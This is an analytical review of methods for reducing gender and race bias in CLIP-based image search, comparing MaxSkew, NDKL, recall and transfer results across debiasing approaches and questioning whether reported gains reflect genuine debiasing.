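Researchers who change a model to reduce its bias usually report MaxSkew or NDKL before and after the change, and take a lower score to mean that the model is fairer. A lower score supports that conclusion only if the ranking still matches the query, because a random order also scores close to zero on a balanced gallery. The change must also act on gender or race and not just damage the embeddings, and the improvement must hold for queries and photographs not used in the debiasing.

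### Learned tokens in front of the query

Berg and colleagues debiased CLIP by putting two learned tokens in front of every query. A token normally represents a word or part of a word, but these two are just lists of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers and leaves the rest of CLIP fixed.

A small neural network called an adversary supplies the training signal. It predicts the gender of the person in a photograph from the photograph's similarity scores for ten queries, such as "A photo of a good person". If it predicts well, the scores must depend on gender. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the tokens to make it fail. In some versions, the researchers also trained the tokens to match photographs with captions from Flickr30K, so that search would not get worse.

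In the table, recall is the share of Flickr captions for which the correct photograph ranked in the top five of 1,000. Random ranking would give a recall of 0.5%.

| Version of CLIP | Gender MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 0.104 | 85.9% |
| Tokens, caption matching only | 0.247 | 0.104 | 90.6% |
| Tokens, adversary only | 0.073 | 0.021 | 64.2% |
| Tokens, both | 0.113 | 0.036 | 88.5% |
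| Fine-tuned text encoder, adversary only | 0.691 | 0.688 | 67.8% |

The tokens trained on both tasks cut the favoured gender's share from about 63% to 56%, and recall went up. The increase came from the extra training on Flickr captions, which raised recall even further without debiasing. Compared with that version, debiasing lowered recall by about two percentage points, a modest loss for halving the skew.

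Training against the adversary alone lowered MaxSkew to 0.073 but also reduced recall by a quarter. Adding two untrained tokens disturbs the query enough to lower recall to 70.1%, so most of this loss did not come from the adversary. Berg and colleagues don't report MaxSkew for untrained tokens, so some of the fall in skew may also come from this disturbance.

They also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts existing parts of CLIP instead of adding tokens. When they fine-tuned the text encoder against the same adversary, MaxSkew rose to 0.691, just below the ceiling of 0.693. On average, about 998 of the top 1,000 faces had the same gender.

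This probably happens because the encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss, which is largest when the adversary is confidently wrong. An adversary that gives each gender a 50% chance has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per photograph. One that gives the correct gender only a 1% chance has a loss of 4.6. The encoder can therefore increase the loss more by misleading the adversary than by hiding gender. If the adversary has learned that men score higher for "smart", the encoder can make women score much higher instead. The adversary then gets nearly every photograph wrong, and the ranking is more skewed than before. The two tokens probably couldn't cause such a large reversal because they have far fewer adjustable numbers than the encoder.

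### Other places to intervene

Other methods change different parts of the search.

| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-clip | Image and text embeddings | Deletes the positions in the embedding that reveal most about gender in labelled photographs |
| Biased Prompts | Text embeddings | Removes the part of a text's embedding that lies along the embeddings of gendered texts, an operation called projection |
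| DeAR | Image embeddings | Adds a learned correction, or residual, that makes gender harder to predict |
| SANER | Text embeddings | Adds a learned correction to neutral texts only, so "a female doctor" stays as it was |
| Re-ranking | The list of results | Reorders or selects photographs until the group shares meet the target |

Most of these methods need photographs with gender or race labels. Biased Prompts and SANER do not, because they work from texts.

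### Fairness at the cost of search

In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that many methods over-debias, lowering the skew but also making the model worse at matching images with text. They attribute this to treating image and text embeddings unequally, or to assuming that bias takes the same form in both. Their method trains a small network to estimate the gender-related part of each image and text embedding, then subtracts that part. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, it lowered gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.080, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%.

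A newer method needs neither training nor labelled photographs. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, calculate the debiased embedding directly from a formula:

1. A language model rewrites the query for each group, for example as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a masculine doctor".
2. The method averages the embeddings of each group's texts and subtracts one average from the other. What the texts share, such as "doctor", largely cancels out, leaving a direction that represents gender.
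3. It splits each image or text embedding into a part along this direction and a remainder.
4. It shrinks the gender part and rescales the embedding to its original length.

The formula for the fourth step balances fairness against damage to the embedding. If the step keeps a fraction r of the gender part, and that part is small to begin with, the damage is about (1 - r)² of what complete removal would cause. The formula sets these two fractions equal, r = (1 - r)², which gives r = 0.38. The step is therefore designed to keep over a third of the gender part, which avoids more than 60% of the damage.

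Lian and colleagues tested this on captioned photographs, which let them measure skew and recall on the same images. They used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and set each group's target to its share of the gallery. On COCO, the groups combine gender with skin tone.

| Method | Flickr30K, MaxSkew@1000 | Flickr30K, recall | COCO, MaxSkew@1000 | COCO, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
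| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Tokens of Berg and colleagues | 0.129 | 87.2% | 0.128 | 77.2% |
| Biased Prompts, simpler version | 0.141 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 74.5% |
| Closed-form solution | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

CLIP-clip and the closed-form solution have nearly the same MaxSkew, but CLIP-clip lost almost eight percentage points of recall on COCO, while the closed-form solution lost less than three. Biased Prompts lost nine points of recall on COCO and didn't reduce the skew at all.

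The guarantee in the title only limits how far the cosine similarities can change. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly guarantee recall or accuracy.

If debiasing removes gender from every text, a request for "a female doctor" may no longer work, and recall and accuracy can also miss this failure. Lian and colleagues tested for it in an image generator, Stable Diffusion, by asking for a specific gender in five occupations where the images matched the request poorly. The original model got the gender right 75% of the time. This fell to 53% with the simpler version of Biased Prompts and stayed at 75% with the closed-form solution. Image search needs a similar test with queries that name a group.

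### Whether the method acted on gender

A score can fall because a method removed gender information from the embeddings, or because it degraded all the information in them. To tell these apart, researchers need a control that changes the embeddings just as much without specifically removing gender information.

An and colleagues ran such a control on their own method, DebiasLens. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the embedding from that list. Each position in the list is called a neuron and tends to respond to something recognisable. The researchers trained the autoencoder without gender labels, then used labels to find neurons that were active for at least 90% of one gender's examples but fewer than 90% of the other's. DebiasLens sets the most active of these neurons for each gender to zero,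 rebuilds the embedding, and mixes 60% of the result with 40% of the original.

Applying this method to the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16 cut gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.219 to 0.071 for queries with adjectives. Applying it to the image encoder cut the score to about 0.14. The table shows the control for the image encoder, in which An and colleagues switched off random neurons instead.

| Bias measured | Share of rebuilt embedding | Random neurons off | Targeted neurons off |
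|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60% | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| Gender | 100% | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Age | 100% | 0.901 | 0.727 |
| Race | 100% | 0.576 | 0.435 |

For gender, the choice of neurons to switch off made almost no difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from passing the images through the autoencoder, so this experiment is not evidence that the method found and removed gender in the image encoder. For age and race, switching off the targeted neurons had a clear effect beyond that of the autoencoder.

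Accuracy results also suggest blurring. On ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, An and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 99.5% to 59.1% when they used only the rebuilt image embeddings. With the 60% mixture it was 97.5%, though a test this easy could miss a good deal of damage.

The evidence for the text encoder is better, since switching off its gender neurons lowered gender skew but hardly affected age skew. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. When An and colleagues varied how much of the rebuilt embedding they mixed in, they listed a score of 0.167 for the text version with none of it. The method changes nothing at that setting, so the score should have been CLIP's 0.219. The fall to 0.071 is 68% if measured from 0.219 and 57% if measured from 0.167.

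The same caution applies to a result from Berg and colleagues. Their tokens, trained only on gender labels, lowered race MaxSkew by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33, which they describe as encouraging. But the matching gender figures show that these were the tokens trained against the adversary alone, which reduced recall by a quarter. A general weakening of the query could account for part of the improvement on race.

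### Changing the results without changing the model

Re-ranking can bring MaxSkew close to zero without changing any embedding. Users of the search engine benefit as much as if the model had changed, but anyone who uses the same model to tag photographs or build another product gets no benefit.

An even simpler approach is to search once for each group. *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ali and co-authors replaced "a photo of a doctor" with separate searches for male and female doctors and merged the top results. This did better than several more elaborate debiasing methods. It works only if the model can tell men from women, and CLIP-clip and DeAR try to remove the information needed to do that. Two systems can therefore have the same low MaxSkew even though gender is much easier to read from one system's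 embeddings than from the other's.

The method of Han and colleagues falls between debiasing a model and re-ranking its results. It adapts the model to each query and then undoes the change. When its gate, described earlier, classes a text query as sensitive, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the 1,024 highest-ranked images.
2. It estimates each person's group by comparing the image's embedding with the average embedding of each group in a labelled dataset.
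3. It gives each image a reward for matching the query, as judged by a fixed CLIP ViT-L/14 model, and subtracts a penalty if the image's group is over-represented among the 1,024.
4. It adjusts the text encoder in ten small steps so that images with high rewards move up.
5. It produces the ranking and resets the encoder before the next query.

With group averages from UTKFace, the method lowered ViT-B/16's gender MaxSkew from 0.114 to 0.051 on UTKFace and from 0.218 to 0.080 on FairFace. As with LinkedIn's re-ranking, this success is partly built in, because the method pushes the top 1,024 images towards equal shares and MaxSkew measures the shares in the top 1,000. The scores still show that the method can estimate people's labelled gender well enough to balance the results without access to those labels. CLIP itself is no fairer afterwards, because the method restores its original weights.

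Applying the balancing penalty selectively protects accuracy. When Han and colleagues applied it to every query, ImageNet accuracy was 54.0%, compared with 70.4% when they applied it only to queries the gate selected. MaxSkew was almost the same either way. The original CLIP model's accuracy was 68.3%, so the gated version appears both fairer and more accurate. But most of the accuracy gain comes from the larger model that judges the matches. When the judge was the same size as the model being adapted, accuracy was only 68.7%, while gender MaxSkew stayed at 0.050. The method is also slow, taking 467 milliseconds for a sensitive query, compared with 4.5 for ordinary CLIP.

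### One number for fairness and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues proposed a combined score so that a method could not look good by ruining the model. Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation (ABLE) is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and a fairness term:

ABLE = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ accuracy + 1 ÷ e^(-MaxSkew))

The fairness term is the favoured group's target share divided by its actual share. It equals 1 when MaxSkew is 0. For the original ViT-B/16 on FairFace, accuracy is 0.683 and the fairness term is e^(-0.218), or 0.804, so ABLE is 0.739. A random ranker would score close to 0, because its accuracy on a thousand classes would be about 0.001.

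ABLE detects useless models, but it sets a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that nobody has justified. Near the values for ViT-B/16, a gain of one percentage point in ImageNet accuracy offsets a rise of about 0.017 in MaxSkew, or about one more percentage point in the favoured gender's share. A search engine for holiday photographs and one for job candidates probably need different trade-offs.

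For gender with equal targets, the fairness term also cannot fall below 0.5, even if every result shows a man. The accuracy term can fall almost to zero, so differences in accuracy can easily outweigh differences in fairness. On FairFace, the original ViT-L/14 has a higher ABLE than Zhang and colleagues' debiased ViT-B/16 (0.791 compared with 0.784), although its MaxSkew is more than twice as high (0.185 compared with 0.080). On UTKFace, Han and colleagues' method has a slightly higher MaxSkew than Zhang and colleagues' method (0.051 compared with 0.048), but its higher ImageNet accuracy gives it a higher ABLE (0.809 compared with 0.794).

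A single number also makes errors harder to notice. In their comparison of gated and ungated balancing, Han and colleagues report an ABLE of 0.582 for balancing every query, but the accuracy of 0.540 and MaxSkew of 0.149 give 0.664. That is higher than the 0.615 they report for no balancing, so by their own metric, balancing every query was better than not balancing. Readers can check this only because the table also lists the separate scores, which are more useful than the combined one.

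### New queries and new faces

Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on ten adjectives, and most published tests of the tokens also use adjectives. An and colleagues tested the tokens on other queries. The table shows gender MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace with the ViT-B/16 encoder, including some scores An and colleagues took from earlier papers.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
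|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Tokens of Berg and colleagues | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| Biased Prompts | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | not reported |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

The tokens cut the skew by 46% for adjectives but by only 11% for occupations and 3% for activities. Testing only adjectives would have greatly overstated the tokens' effect on a search for "a photo of an engineer". Debiasing with Biased Prompts made the results for occupations and stereotypes more skewed. SANER and DebiasLens improved the results for every kind of query for which An and colleagues list a score, so debiasing can work across different kinds of query.

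Transfer to new photographs is harder to judge. When Berg and colleagues trained tokens on FairFace and tested them on UTKFace, MaxSkew fell by 37% but NDKL rose by 17%. Both scores were close to zero from the start, so the percentages exaggerate the conflict between the metrics. MaxSkew went from 0.034 to about 0.021, which means the favoured gender lost about six places out of 1,000. A random order would have a MaxSkew of about 0.025. NDKL rose from 0.014 to 0.016. There was almost no skew to remove, so the test provides little evidence about whether debiasing carries over.

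The reverse test is more informative because FairFace had plenty of skew to reduce. Tokens trained on UTKFace lowered MaxSkew on FairFace by only 8%, from 0.233 to about 0.213, and raised NDKL by 4%. Berg and colleagues suggest that FairFace works better for training because its training set is about four times as large.

Debiasing on one set of faces can increase the skew on another. Zhang and colleagues applied CLIP-clip to the ViT-B/32 encoder. Gender MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.138 to 0.107 when they chose dimensions using labelled faces from FairFace, but rose to 0.253, nearly double the original value, when they used labelled faces from UTKFace.

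DebiasLens did better on photographs from outside its training dataset. An and colleagues trained its image autoencoder on FairFace, but on PATA's photographs of people in scenes, the method halved the gender score for adjectives from 0.141 to 0.071. It also lowered the scores for occupations and stereotypes, though the score for activities rose from 0.102 to 0.119.

### The FACET results

Several recent papers use FACET as a harder test of transfer. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) has 32,000 images of 50,000 people in 52 categories, such as guitarist, nurse and skateboarder. Trained annotators labelled each person's perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. The images show whole bodies and backgrounds, unlike the cropped faces that most debiasing methods train on.

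The table shows gender MaxSkew for ViT-B/16, using FairFace wherever a method needs labelled images.

| Method | FairFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.478 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 |
| Biased Prompts | 0.161 | 0.460 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.080 | 0.446 |
| Han and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.114 |

With group averages from UTKFace instead, Han and colleagues' method reached 0.053 on FACET. We can conclude from these scores that the new method transferred to realistic photographs and the older ones didn't only if a ranking unaffected by gender would score near zero on FACET. That requires a balanced gallery or a target that matches the gallery.

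Neither seems to be true. Han and colleagues' method pushes results towards equal shares and gets a very low score, so the target must be equal or nearly equal shares.

The scores of the undebiased models suggest that the gallery is also unbalanced. Zhang and colleagues tested four CLIP-type encoders. The encoders' gender scores range from 0.138 to 0.218 on FairFace, but only from 0.478 to 0.487 on FACET. We would expect such similar scores on FACET if the make-up of the gallery largely determined them.

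If the gallery is unbalanced, a small drop in the score can be a sizable share of the improvement that was possible. A method that removed every trace of gender from the embeddings would return men and women roughly in proportion to the gallery, apart from differences in the scenes around them. Its score would be around that of a random ranking, which is about 0.18 if men make up 60% of the gallery and 0.41 if they make up 75%. Zhang and colleagues' method lowered the score by 0.032, which is about 11% of the possible improvement in the first case and 44% in the second. In either case, a method could get as low as 0.053 only by showing women more often than their share of the gallery. That may be the right goal for a search engine, but it is not a better way of removing gender from the model. Publishing a random ranker's score on FACET would show how much of the 0.478 any method of this kind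 could have removed.

Han and colleagues' success also doesn't extend to age on FACET, where MaxSkew fell only from 0.744 to 0.742. Their method can balance only the groups it can recognise, and they suggest that signs of age are harder to detect when faces are small or partly hidden.

### Captioning and question answering

Many systems use CLIP's image encoder for tasks other than search. Berg and colleagues repeated the audit of degrading labels with a version of CLIP debiased for gender. The share of White people's photographs that received a crime-related label fell from 26.9% to 14.9%, and it fell for every other racial group too. But the share that received a non-human label rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for both Black and White people. These rates are low, but a method judged only by MaxSkew could increase one of the most offensive kinds of error without anyone noticing.

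Ramos and colleagues studied systems that describe pictures or answer questions about them. They chose ten OpenCLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model. They kept both parts fixed and trained only a small network between them, using identical data each time. They measured bias in the finished systems, for example as the gap in accuracy between questions about lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people.

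If bias carried over, the most biased CLIP models should have produced the most biased systems. Ramos and colleagues calculated 28 rank correlations across bias measures, tasks and attributes. The strongest was 0.61, between a CLIP model's bias on ethnicity and the finished system's bias on skin tone, with p = 0.06. This is weak evidence for the best of 28 results, because 28 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about three times out of four.

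Ramos and colleagues think that training models for the same language model makes their image embeddings more alike, which evens out their biases. They measured how similarly each pair of models arranged the same photographs, and the average similarity rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. This fits their explanation, although small remaining differences could still affect how a system treats particular groups.

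The study gives no reason to expect a lower MaxSkew to make a captioning system fairer, but it can't rule that out. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss many moderate relationships. The models also differed in size and training data, and none had been debiased. A more direct test would build one captioning system from a CLIP model and another from a debiased copy of that model, then compare how the two describe the same photographs.
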